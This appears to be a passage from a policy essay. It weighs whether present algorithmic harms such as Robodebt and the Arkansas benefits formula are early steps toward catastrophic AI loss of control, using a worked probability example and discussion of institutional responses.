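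The influential *International AI Safety Report* is an example of such an institutional choice, and both sides could cite it as evidence. It stopped covering bias and privacy in the year it turned to emerging risks, which looks like displacement. If the United Nations panel covers those subjects well, the change will have been a sensible division of labour. To settle the wider question, researchers could track the money and staff time that governments and foundations give to each kind of risk, and check whether spending on present harms falls at bodies that take up catastrophic risks, relative to similar bodies that do not.

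### Present failures as early stages of a larger risk

The dispute would matter less if present harms and catastrophe were parts of one problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can make other disasters more likely or worse, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes control. For example, people who distrust their government after a welfare scandal like Robodebt may ignore its advice in a pandemic, which would also harm people the scheme never billed.

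A stronger view is that cases such as the Arkansas formula are themselves the first steps of gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step on a path to disaster doesn't automatically support the rest. Suppose a permanent loss of control requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have. The chance of all five is about 3%. If today's scandals prove that the first step has happened, the chance doubles to about 6%. That is a serious increase, but disaster would still be unlikely.

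The same scandals can also lower the estimate. Australian courts helped to end Robodebt, and an American judge ordered the government to withdraw its letters to the humanities scholars. If such cases persuade someone to lower their estimate of the chance of failing to recover from 50% to 25%, the total returns to about 3%. The effect of present failures on the estimate therefore depends on how often they happen and how institutions respond to them.

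By that standard, some cases look more like early stages than others. Robodebt did far more known damage than Australia's home-care algorithm, but it was unlawful, and a court could declare it so. The law forbids assessors to change the home-care algorithm's result, so a court that applies the law correctly can't let them use their own judgement again, though Parliament still can.
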